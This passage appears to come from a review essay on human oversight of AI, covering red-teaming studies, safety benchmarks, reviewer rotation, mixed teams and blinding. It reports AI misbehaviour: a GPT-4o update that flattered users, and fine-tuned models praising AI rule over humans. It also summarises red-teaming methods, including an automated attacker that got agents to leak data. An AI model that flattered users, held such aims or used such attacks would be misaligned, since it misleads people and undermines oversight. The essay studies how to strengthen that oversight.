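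Specialists may also find more failures of the same kinds rather than new kinds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared tests that specialists had assembled with tests that a computer had assembled at random from the same stock of known techniques. The specialists' tests succeeded more often on average against every model. But on the two models easiest to break, both methods tended to succeed on the same combinations of model and subject (rank correlation 0.93 across ten combinations). The paper concludes that the specialists improved attacks on weak points that random search already exposed, and did not uncover different ones.

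The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten combinations come from only two models. If one model were weaker than the other in all five subjects, the correlation would average about 0.76 even if the two methods completely differed, with no relationship between them, in which subjects they found weakest within each model. Both methods also drew on the same stock of techniques, so neither could have found anything outside it. The comparison does show how specialists narrow their search. They relied on a small set of techniques that worked and left out many that the random search tried, some of which did nothing or made an attack less likely to succeed. This is good practice against known weaknesses, but it would make a specialist slow to discover that a technique that had never worked before now works on a new model.

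### What earlier work leads testers to look for

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse prompt collections for testing language models. Six had worked on red-teaming for about two years, seven for one year, and many for only a few months. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. Because none had done this work for long, the interviews can't show how years of testing affect people, but they do show that testers bring habits from what they did before.

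Twenty of the 22 people treated red-teaming as a search and judged their work by how much of the space of possible prompts they had covered and how often their attacks succeeded. One described that space as giant and impossible for anyone to cross. The remaining two treated red-teaming as detecting bad content in categories fixed beforehand. One looked for answers that contradicted each other and the other looked for hate speech, both long-standing problems in language processing.

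This seems to have affected what they tested. Nineteen participants tested models with single questions, and only three studied conversations of several turns. Both people who thought in terms of detection were among those three. If the two things were unrelated, this would happen by chance about once in 77 times. It is only a hint, because it rests on two people and a pattern noticed after the fact. Still, some failures appear only as a conversation develops, and a tester who sends single questions will never see them, however many they send.

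Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the two approaches to academic training. People who came from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward, saw the task as a search, while people from language processing saw it as detection. The link is loose, though, since fourteen participants described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing, yet only two took the detection view. Those two had carried it over from a particular problem they had worked on earlier, rather than from their field as a whole. If that is typical, a manager who wants testers with different habits should ask what they last worked on as well as what they studied.

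Existing lists of harms narrowed the work further. People who reused a collection of prompts usually kept its categories and rarely questioned them. When they chose harms themselves, they followed their own sense of what was serious or plausible. One concentrated on illegal activity because it seemed worse than false news about celebrities. Another, whose team was collecting social stigmas to test for, kept those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A few did question what they reused, and one removed about 100 prompts on copyright from a well-known collection because he disagreed with their labels.

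Two of the participants had started from conversations between people and models. One set up 22 categories before the testing began, and the other read the conversations first and then sorted them into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that categories set in advance may overlook harms nobody expected, while sorting afterwards can catch them but depends more on the sorter's judgement.

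People from other fields might have questioned the lists, but none of the 22 had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar gap in companies, where most red-teamers know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. Employers also influence what counts as red-teaming. In *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, red-teamers from different organisations defined it in different and sometimes conflicting ways, and those in industry often worked under tighter practical constraints.

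### A fixed list of harms or a tester's experience

Lists matter most in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for comparing models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people were aware of the risk and whether they understood it.

| Kind of risk the benchmark covers | Benchmarks | Share |
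|---|---|---|
| Known and understood, such as bias tested with set phrases | 170 | 81% |
| Expected, but not yet well understood | 33 | 16% |
| Documented in research, but overlooked in safety testing | 5 | 2% |
| Wholly unforeseen | 2 | 1% |

Part of this imbalance is unavoidable. Whoever writes a benchmark has to write the questions and decide what counts as a failure, which is hard to do for a failure nobody has imagined. The two exceptions left room for surprises. In one, a language model wrote the test questions, and in the other, several models interacted. The figures count benchmarks, not hours of testing or faults found, so they don't mean that testers spend only 1% of their effort on unforeseen failures. A more avoidable weakness is that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks list the risks they leave out, so people who rely on the other 138 aren't told where else to look.

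One way to test whether such gaps are due to the people or to the list is to keep the tester the same and change only the instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, did this with an AI model as the tester, so the tester's experience could not vary. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers and wrote nine versions of each, one for every combination of three types of harm and three levels of detail. The AI tester then used all 45 versions to test five target models.

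About 17% of the 20,812 usable attempts succeeded. A typical change in the type of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, which would raise the success rate from 17% to about 20%. A typical change in the model being tested multiplied the odds by 1.31, which would raise the rate to about 21%. The type of harm the tester was told to look for therefore mattered nearly as much as the model it was testing. More detailed instructions did not reliably help, and for two of the three types of harm, the tester succeeded less often the more precisely the instructions named the target.

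So a list can change the results with experience held constant, though experience may still have an effect of its own. Feffer and colleagues counted successful attacks rather than kinds of failure. They found a higher success rate when instructions contained examples (22%, against 14% without), although other differences between the five originals could explain this. If examples work by giving testers something to copy, as they did for the students who wrote questions for Parmar and colleagues, they could increase the number of failures found while reducing the number of different kinds.

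Instructions to human red-teamers vary at least as much. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people, and found instructions ranging from a request to make the AI "behave badly" to a single named risk with its own subcategories. Two programmes that seem to test the same model for the same harm may have given their testers quite different tasks.

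*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that testers who work from a list of harms will miss any harm that isn't on it, however skilled they are. Its main example is cryptography, where academics judged systems by their mathematics for about two decades. Then, in 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it came from badly built or badly installed systems and from exploited human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later discovered whole classes of hardware attack that better mathematics had not revealed.

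This example makes it harder to separate the effect of the list from the effect of experience, because the cryptographers wrote the list themselves and left out what their training had left out. A list of harms is one way experienced people pass their blind spots on to newcomers. If so, replacing veterans with newcomers while keeping the veterans' list would achieve little.

Gaikwad's own experiment is less persuasive than the history. It used 75 harmful requests from an English benchmark, which a program translated into five other languages. An open model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 to the 375 translated requests (9%). Because the same 75 requests were repeated in each language, they count for less than 375 separate tests, and software graded the answers. More importantly, the harms were the same in every language, so the experiment exposed known harms that testing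 in English had missed, but no new kinds of harm.

A trial of veterans and newcomers, with and without the list, would separate the two explanations. If the list is responsible, newcomers who use it should miss the same faults as veterans, and veterans should find more without it. If experience is responsible, veterans should still miss those faults without the list, and newcomers should find them.

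### What ordinary users find

Most ordinary users have never seen the list. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how users look for harmful behaviour in algorithms. The users' own experience of social bias strongly influenced where they searched and how they interpreted the results. Working in groups helped because one person could often make sense of what had puzzled another.

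In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) gave 17 people without technical backgrounds a tool for examining a model that rates how toxic online comments are. The participants rediscovered problems that formal audits had already reported. They also raised some that had received little attention: the model was too lenient with veiled hate and too strict with slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted.

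This is good evidence that outsiders add something, but not that their inexperience does. People who recognise a reclaimed slur are new to auditing, but they know more about the subject than most professional auditors. Neither study gave professionals the same task for the same length of time, so professionals might also have found these problems if anyone had asked them to look.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that face stereotypes tried to make a model misbehave. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded and 14 were ambiguous. This study, too, had no comparison group of professionals, so we can't tell whether professionals would have found the same failures.

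Insiders sometimes find failures that outsiders miss. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that its researchers collected attacks from online workers, then tested the models informally themselves and found successful types of attack that were absent from the workers' data. The paper suggests that more people with specialist knowledge might have supplied them. If people find the faults their background prepares them for, insiders and outsiders should each find some that the other group misses, which is the main argument for mixed teams.

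Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, tried to get some of this variety without recruiting anyone. They had a language model rewrite test prompts while playing either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. Each version of the experiment produced about 2,000 prompts. The variety score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Character | Attacks that succeeded | Variety of wording |
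|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Expert: political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| User: stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| User: yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Many generated experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| Many generated users | 15% | 0.67 |

The simulated users produced more varied prompts than the simulated experts, but fewer that worked. With many characters of each type, the experts had about 460 successes and the users about 300. The users would make as many new discoveries as the experts only if each of their successes were about one and a half times as likely to reveal something new.

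It is unknown whether they were, since two prompts can share no words and still expose the same fault. The "experts" differ from the other characters in occupation, as a political strategist differs from a yoga instructor, not in years spent testing models. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, so the results may reflect how that model portrays yoga instructors more than how real ones behave. Deng and colleagues say that they did not set out to imitate people realistically and that the characters can be stereotyped. The simulation suggests that there may be a trade-off between how varied prompts are and how often they succeed, which is worth testing with people.

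### Three failures and who noticed them

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the failure, reports that experienced staff had talked to the model before the release, as they do with every new model, and that some of them had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. None of the tests that the company used to decide on releases measured flattery.

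Some experienced testers noticed something wrong here, and the organisation failed to act on it. They were concerned about the model's tone and style, but nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly reported flattery, a fault researchers already knew language models had. Testers are easy to overrule when they can say only that something feels wrong. The naval commander who doubted a missile report had a similar reaction, but he could say what was missing.

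OpenAI's decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. The company has not said how many testers were uneasy about this update, or how often they feel the same about updates that turn out to be fine. Without those figures, it is unclear whether OpenAI ignored a reliable warning or weak evidence from testers who often have doubts.

Emergent misalignment, also from 2025, was new to nearly everyone. In the paper that named it, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user was not told about. The trained model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including praise for the idea of AI ruling over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

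The researchers, who were experienced in the field, came across this effect by accident during other work, recognised that it was strange, and followed it up. The failure was in prediction. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

That survey can't show that expertise makes people worse at spotting new failures. People can notice a failure they didn't predict, as the discoverers of this one did. The survey also asked only experts, so it can't show whether beginners would have predicted the failure any better. It does show that a list of failures drawn up by these experts in 2024 would almost certainly have left this one out.

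The third case, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), involves a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models in order to make them more resistant. On scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues had run, it found working attacks in far more of them than the human contestants had. The paper adds that this does not make the model better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it did not consider.

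During its training, GPT-Red also produced a type of attack that was new to Wallace and colleagues and worked on a wide range of models. Another group discovered it independently at about the same time. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, so this discovery, too, was acted on. There is no record of how many human testers had examined the same models without finding this weakness, or how experienced they were.

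The discovery doesn't refute Gaikwad's claim that automated testing can't get beyond its list. People had set GPT-Red's goals, such as getting an agent to leak private data, and it found a new route to a harm that was already on the list. With the flattery and the emergent misalignment, somebody first had to realise that the behaviour was a problem.

Three cases can't show how often experienced testers miss new kinds of failure, and more cases collected in the same way wouldn't fix this. The public hears about a failure only if somebody notices it and an organisation decides to write about it. Organisations seldom write about faults that testers catch just before a release, which makes testers look worse than they are. Testers also look better than they are, because nobody can report a fault that is still unnoticed. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

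Case reports are no better for comparing veterans with newcomers. Suppose that veterans make up 80% of a company's testers and that experience makes no difference. Veterans will still account for about 80% of the missed failures. To measure each group's miss rate, researchers have to plant failures, for example by secretly training an objective into a model and having testers search for it without knowing what it is.

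## Tests of rotating reviewers and adding newcomers

A company worried about its experienced reviewers' blind spots can move them to another model, which removes their familiarity but keeps their skill, or replace them with newcomers, which removes both. The field records of inspectors support moving people. But those inspectors mostly changed sites for routine scheduling reasons, and nobody moved them to test whether it helped. Accounting offers a better test because governments have made rotation compulsory.

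### Compulsory rotation of audit partners

An audit partner is the senior accountant who leads an outside firm's yearly check of a company's accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States cut the maximum time a lead partner could serve one client from seven years to five, and raised the required wait before returning from two years to five. The accounting firm keeps the client and assigns another partner, who is new to the client's accounts but not to auditing. An AI developer would make a similar change by replacing one experienced safety reviewer of a model with another.

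Compulsory changes are informative because they happen on a fixed schedule. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, studied 3,852 partner changes among 3,333 clients of six large US firms between 2008 and 2014. Of these changes, 38% came before the five-year limit. Clients were more likely than usual to have published accounts that they later had to correct in the year before an early change, but not in the new partner's first year. The firm may have removed a partner whose audits were going badly, so a comparison of those two years could wrongly credit the new partner's fresh eyes for the improvement.

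The most direct evidence for rotation comes from China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used records of audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Most researchers see only the published accounts and have to guess what the auditor caught. Lennox and colleagues found better audits in the years immediately before and after a compulsory change of partner. A new partner's fresh view can explain the improvement after the change, but not the one before it. A partner who is about to leave may take more care because a successor will soon go through the work, which supporters of rotation call a peer review effect. If so, rotating AI overseers could improve oversight in the departing overseer's last weeks with a model as well as in the replacement's first.

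Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) also found a gain in the three years after compulsory rotation at 273 listed companies in China. The gain was largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. Rotation brought no improvement where legal institutions were more developed or a few large firms dominated the market.

Gipper and colleagues checked many signs of a poor audit in the United States and found that hardly any changed with the partner's time on the job. The signs included later corrections to the accounts, scores that estimate the likelihood of fraud, problems that inspectors found in the auditors' work, and unusually large accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash, and unusually large ones can mean that managers have manipulated the figures. The study could have detected a change in accruals as small as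 0.07% of a company's assets per year.

However, accruals depend mostly on the company, and the results are less precise for measures that more directly reflect what auditors missed. Accounting firms inspected about a tenth of the audits in the sample themselves and found serious problems in 8.8% of the audits they inspected. In an additional analysis, that share rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each extra year of the partner's term (p = 0.09), or 3.2 points between the first year and the fifth. Gipper and colleagues rightly treat this result with caution because they ran many tests, but the study can't rule out an increase of that size, which would be large enough to matter.

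The one clear exception was that companies were more likely to announce errors in their published accounts in the two years after a change of partner. Companies made such announcements in 6% of all years. New partners seem to uncover old mistakes, but their predecessors do not seem to have become more careless, since the faulty accounts did not come disproportionately from the end of a partner's term. New partners may notice more, or they may be more willing to object because they never approved the old accounts and have less to lose by admitting the errors.

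The difference between China and the United States also suggests that rotation affects auditors' willingness to object. The pattern that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found is roughly that rotation helps most where courts and regulators do little to punish auditors who are reluctant to upset a client. We would expect this if familiarity mainly made auditors reluctant, whereas rotation should help everywhere if familiarity mainly dulled their attention. Strict regulation could also force auditors to stay attentive, so the inference is tentative. Such reluctance would matter more for a safety reviewer who works beside the team that built a model than for an annotator who has never met them.

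US rotation is also a small change. At the median, partners work only 4.5% of an audit's hours, and the firm can keep the rest of the team. If the team's habits cause the blind spot, changing its leader may do little. An AI developer that appoints a new head of testing but keeps the same testers and checklists might also see little effect.

### What new auditors don't know

Auditors learn how a client's business works, which of its transactions are complicated and where mistakes usually arise. A new partner starts without this knowledge. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that US companies' financial reports were worse in the first two years with a new partner than in the last two with the old one. At the four largest accounting firms the problem occurred mostly in the first year, while at smaller firms it lasted at least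 three years. Partners who were not their city's leading specialists in the client's industry also had more trouble. Expertise therefore seems to reduce the harm from losing familiarity with a client, which is another reason to reassign experienced reviewers instead of replacing them with beginners.

Gipper and colleagues question how Litt and colleagues dated the partner changes. US partners' names were not public, so Litt and colleagues looked at companies that had recently hired a new accounting firm and assumed that the partner changed exactly five years later. Early changes turned out to be common, so many of the assumed dates must be wrong. Random errors would normally hide a real difference rather than create a false one, but these errors may not be random, because early changes tend to follow poor audits.

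Another US study, by Whited, Kuang and colleagues, examined 171 compulsory partner changes, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). It found no material improvement afterwards and, CFO Dive reports, some evidence that material misstatements became more likely in the first year or years. Gipper and colleagues found no such increase in a much larger sample, so any harm from changing the partner alone is probably small on average.

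Changing accounting firms removes far more knowledge. Gipper and colleagues' data included 431 such changes. In the first year, the new auditor was more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's financial controls, and the regulator's inspectors were more likely to find that the auditor had not done enough work to support its opinion. Newcomers may therefore have caught more control weaknesses while doing less thorough work overall. Companies often change firms when something is already wrong, which could also explain part of both results.

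When audit firms rotated partners, total audit hours rose in the first year and then declined, while fees fell at first and then recovered. Partners who were newer to the role needed more extra hours than experienced ones. For large clients, firms seem to have the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one before the handover. This probably saves time, but it could also pass on the old partner's view of what is safe to ignore. Similarly, an AI safety reviewer who spends a month learning a model from a predecessor may pick up the predecessor's blind spots.

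Rotating people back later also carries a risk. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* examines partners who returned to a former client after the compulsory break, and reports that they treated the client more favourably, as measured by how often they qualified their approval of its accounts. Clients were also more likely to get their old partner back if the replacement had just required large corrections. Among medical-device investigators, by contrast, returning after a colleague's visit was associated with fewer recalls. The results may differ because companies have some influence over who audits them, whereas device makers do not choose their investigators. A developer that rotates reviewers should keep the team whose model is under review from asking for a favourite reviewer back.

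### When a weaker second reviewer helps

A manager can also keep the experienced reviewer and add a second one. Whether this works depends on how good each reviewer is and how often both miss the same failure.

Suppose two veterans of the same model each miss 30% of novel failures. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But people with similar training and habits tend to miss the same things. Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, and let ρ be the correlation between the two people's scores. If p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates, then

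P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from shared blind spots. With a correlation of 0.6, the two veterans both miss about 22% of the failures (0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216).

Suppose a newcomer replaces one of the veterans. The newcomer misses 50% of novel failures, but those misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the remaining veteran's. The new pair misses 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.229 = 0.173, or about 17%, of novel failures. This pair catches more than the two veterans did, even though the newcomer is a much worse reviewer than the veteran who left.

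| Pair (invented figures) | Miss rates | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two veterans of the same model | 30% and 30% | 0.6 | 22% |
| Veteran and newcomer | 30% and 50% | 0.1 | 17% |
| Veteran and a veteran of another model | 30% and 35% | 0.3 | 17% |
| Two newcomers | 50% and 50% | 0 | 25% |

Two newcomers do worse than two veterans, even if the newcomers' misses are unrelated. In this example, a veteran reviewer of another model does as well as the newcomer, despite missing slightly more than the resident veteran and sharing some of the same habits.

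The newcomer's advantage disappears once the correlation with the veteran reaches (0.216 − 0.15) / 0.229 = 0.29. That is a low threshold, because some failures are harder than others for everyone. For example, if the veteran misses 10% of the easy half of failures and 50% of the hard half, and the newcomer misses 20% and 80%, their averages are still 30% and 50%. Even if they share no habits, so that their misses are unrelated within each half, they both miss the same (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 21% of failures, a correlation of 0.26. Differences in difficulty alone therefore remove nearly all of the benefit. The case for pairing depends on veterans missing things that are easy for a newcomer, as the fingerprint analysts did when they overlooked the large gorilla.

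The mixed pair may also raise more false alarms. Suppose a veteran flags 10% of sound cases and a newcomer flags 30%, with the same correlations as for their misses. If one flag stops a case, two veterans stop 14% of sound cases and the mixed pair stops 36%. The signal-detection sensitivity (d') is about 1.9 for the two veterans together and 1.3 for the mixed pair. The veterans could match the mixed pair's hit rate by flagging cases more readily, and would then stop only about 17% of sound cases.

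Telling veterans to flag more works only if the novel failure makes them at least a little suspicious. If they skip the part of the transcript that contains it, they will miss it however strict they are, and only someone who reads that part can help. A study of pairs therefore has to report false alarms as well as misses, and compare pairs of one veteran and one newcomer with pairs of veterans who have been told to flag more.

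### Whether newcomers add ideas or make others think harder

The calculation assumes that two people judge each case separately. Many teams discuss cases together, and a newcomer could then help in other ways.

Choi and Thompson (2005), in *Old wine in a new bottle*, ran two experiments on groups that had to produce ideas. They moved some members between groups at random and kept other groups unchanged. Jarrett (2005), in *New team members spark group creativity*, describes one of the experiments. First, 33 groups of three people listed ways to sort 12 vegetables. About half of the groups then exchanged one member, and all of them listed uses for a cardboard box. The two sets of groups had done equally well with the vegetables, but those with a new member thought of more uses for the box and more kinds of use.

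Red-teamers should care about the number of different kinds of ideas, since fifty versions of one attack reveal less than five distinct ones. Choi and Thompson also found that newcomers who had produced many ideas in their previous group made the existing members more creative, so the benefit went beyond the newcomers' own contributions.

The newcomers in these experiments had just done the same work in another group, so the experiments resemble two companies exchanging red-teamers more than a company hiring beginners. Productive newcomers helped most, which is a further argument for exchanging capable people. However, the groups had been together for only one short task, and listing uses for a box does not require judging whether anything is wrong.

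Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale tested whether newcomers help a group by bringing new ideas. In their experiment, described by the Kellogg School of Management (2009), a newcomer joined each group about five minutes after it started working on a problem. Some newcomers belonged to the same social group as the existing members and others were outsiders. The researchers also varied whether the newcomer agreed with none, one or two of the members. Groups with an outsider were more likely to solve the problem, but not because the outsider contributed new ideas. Having an outsider present seems to have made the existing members think harder about their own disagreements.

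Groups with an outsider also felt less confident and thought they had worked together less effectively, even though they did better. Jarrett (2007), in *Mixing your teams up is key to group creativity*, reports a similar mismatch in Charlan Nemeth and Margaret Ormiston's experiment with 41 teams. People found stable teams friendlier and more comfortable, but keeping the same members made teams less creative. A manager who asks overseers whether a mixed team is working well could therefore get the wrong answer.

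The outsiders in Phillips and colleagues' experiment differed from the group socially, not in experience. If social difference is what makes people think harder, a new recruit from the same university course as the rest of the team may have little effect, while a veteran from another department might have a large one. The groups also knew they had a problem to solve, whereas a reviewer approving routine requests has less to think hard about.

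Newcomers who have useful information may struggle to convey it. Phlegar, del Rosario and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 370 teams of three, according to Silicon Canals. Two members chatted online for five minutes about what makes a good airline pilot, while the third, the newcomer, watched a nature video. All three then chose the best of four applicants for a pilot's job, and one member had information that the others lacked. The share of teams that chose correctly was 28.7% when an original member had that information and 15% when the newcomer did.

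A random choice among four applicants would be right 25% of the time, so teams whose newcomer had the key information did worse than guessing. Researchers usually design such experiments so that the shared facts favour the wrong applicant, which would explain how this could happen. Five minutes of conversation between two strangers was enough to put the newcomer at a disadvantage. A safety team that has worked together for two years could be much harder for a newcomer to persuade.

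This matters because a newcomer's warning is likely to be a vague feeling that something is wrong. Experienced testers had that feeling about the flattering version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI released it anyway. A new employee with the same feeling would have found it even harder to stop the release. Teams can protect newcomers' judgements by having everyone record a verdict before any discussion, and by investigating a flag even if only one person raised it. They can still discuss the case afterwards, when the newcomer's presence may make the veterans reconsider.

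### Mentoring new reviewers

Many organisations already pair newcomers with veterans, but they do it to help the newcomer learn. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, tested whether such pairing works at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the journal whose reviewers' scores mostly declined over time. For four years, they randomly assigned new reviewers to receive either the usual written guidance alone or the guidance and a mentor. The mentors came from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. Each mentor reviewed the same first three manuscripts as the newcomer, and the two were supposed to discuss each one by email or telephone.

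The 24 reviewers who had mentors averaged 3.5 out of 5 over those first reviews, and the 22 without mentors averaged 3.4, a difference of 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.6). Editors notice a difference of about half a point, so the interval barely includes a noticeable benefit. The mentored reviewers had also had more training beforehand, which should have helped them. Four others in the mentoring group never contacted their mentors, but including them made essentially no difference.

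The mentoring was light, averaging 2.6 contacts over three reviews, and nobody recorded what the pairs discussed. Houry and colleagues suggest that teaching people to analyse and write requires far more time and faster feedback than a journal run by volunteers can provide. A company that pays its overseers could offer more, so the result is weaker evidence about intensive training.

Houry and colleagues measured the quality of each newcomer's reviews, not what the newcomer and mentor found between them, so their trial doesn't show whether pairing people catches more failures. A newcomer whose review scored a mediocre 3 could still have pointed out a flaw that the mentor missed. Comparing the two reviews of each shared manuscript could show how often this happened, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

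Mentoring could undo the benefit of pairing, since it aims to make the newcomer think like the veteran. The newcomer in the earlier example misses 50% of novel failures and has a correlation of 0.1 with the veteran. If mentoring reduced the misses to 40% but raised the correlation to 0.5, the newcomer would be a better reviewer, but the pair would miss 23% of novel failures instead of 17%, slightly more than two veterans would. A team that wants the benefits of both mentoring and pairing could have the newcomer judge cases alone for the first few months, and compare notes with the veteran only after both have submitted their verdicts.

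### Rotation and mixed teams in AI oversight

Without direct tests on AI overseers, we have to rely on evidence from auditors, students and journal reviewers. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of coding agents' work as they gained experience, and recommend rotating reviewers. They suggest that projects limit the share of agents' pull requests that any one person reviews, recheck long runs of approvals from one reviewer, and show reviewers how their approval rates have changed alongside the defects found later. They did not test any of these measures.

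Yu and colleagues found a similar rise in approval for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which they believe reflects a change in the reviewers. If so, moving someone from Copilot's work to Devin's would do little, because they would be lenient there too. The reviewer would need to spend time reviewing human-written code or doing something else entirely. If the agents had simply improved, no rotation would be necessary.

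Anthropic tested its weapons classifiers with a mixed pool of red-teamers, and some user audits had people work in groups. None of this work shows whether a mixed group finds more kinds of failure than an equally large group of veterans.

A developer with several models could measure the effect of rotation on its own staff. It could randomly assign the reviewers of one model to move to another model either this month or next month. Before the second group moves, both groups would review the same set of transcripts with planted failures, drawn from both models. Comparing the groups on their original model would show whether time away restores scrutiny, and comparing them on the other model would show how quickly the first group learns it.

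## Tests of blinding, planted failures and broader instructions

Rotation and pairing change who reviews a case, but a manager can also keep the same reviewers and change what they know about a case, how they practise, or what they are told to look for. Hospitals, forensic laboratories, airports and restaurant inspectors have tried such changes, and AI developers now test auditors on models with deliberately hidden faults.

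### What to hide from a reviewer

An overseer could review work without knowing a colleague's verdict, which model or team produced the work, or whether it contains a fault. Each kind of blinding deals with a different problem.

Hiding a colleague's verdict keeps a reviewer from copying it, but two reviewers can still miss the same fault independently, as veterans with the same habits might.

Hiding the name of the model or team removes expectations that come with the name. Some of the programmers in Khojah and colleagues' study said they looked for different things in code with an AI label. But a reviewer who has read one agent's logs for a year would probably recognise its style without the name, as Russell and colleagues' best annotators recognised AI-written articles. Hiding the name also withholds useful information if the agent is known to delete backups. And it does not reduce mental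 set, because reviewers can recognise a familiar pattern without knowing its source.

People make a special effort when they know they are being tested. Hiding whether there is a fault prevents this, so the test measures their normal work more accurately, though it doesn't make them better at spotting faults. Hiding faults also lets a manager plant them in real work, which might keep reviewers alert.

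### When the second reader can't see the first verdict

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Some centres hide the first reader's opinion from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared 382,490 women whose second reader was blinded in this way with 736,701 whose second reader was not.

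Second readers did copy first readers, but only when the first reader wanted a recall. Among women attending for the first time, the second reader agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time if the first verdict was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, the second asked for one in 2.3% of cases, whether or not the verdict was visible. This is reassuring, because an all-clear is the verdict that would spread a miss from one overseer to another. The all-clear may have had no influence because first readers clear about 95% of women, so it gives the second reader little information.

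A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, found a larger effect on the share of cancers caught. In that study, the programme recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. The table counts each pair of readers, together with the rule for settling their disagreements, as a single overseer. It also gives the sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) calculated from the published rates.

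| Measure | England, blinded | England, not blinded | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, not blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| False alarms | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| d' | 2.80 | 2.77 | 2.90 | 2.70 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The rule for settling disagreements probably explains much of the contrast. In the Netherlands, one reader's alarm was enough to recall a woman, so a second reader who judged independently could only add recalls. With blinding, readers caught more cancers and raised more false alarms. In England, if the second reader copied the first reader's alarm, a healthy woman could be sent for further tests without a third opinion, and blinding mainly prevented that. A company that lets either of two reviewers stop an agent's request should therefore expect more catches and more false alarms from blinding, while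 one that sends disputes to a third person should mainly expect fewer false alarms.

Neither comparison was a randomised trial. In England, first readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09%, compared with 5.35%), although they had no earlier verdict to copy. Other differences between the centres or their patients must therefore explain part of the gap. But six centres that used both methods showed a similar drop in recalls. In the Netherlands, the number of cancers found at screening did not clearly differ. The share caught was higher and fewer cancers appeared between screenings, but this could partly reflect differences between the women.

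Overseers may be more likely to copy a colleague's verdict when that colleague outranks them. Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, summarises a 2020 article on examiners who check one another's comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. According to the summary, checkers are biased when they know the first conclusion, and higher-status examiners have a large influence on discussions. This is another reason for newcomers to record their verdicts before they see a veteran's.

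### Reading the same cases in a different order

Two readers might also miss the same cancers because both are tired by the end of a batch. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a remedy at 46 English screening centres. For one year, software randomly assigned each batch of mammograms, typically from about 35 women, to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. If attention fades over a batch, opposite orders ensure that one reader is fresh for the mammograms the other reads last.

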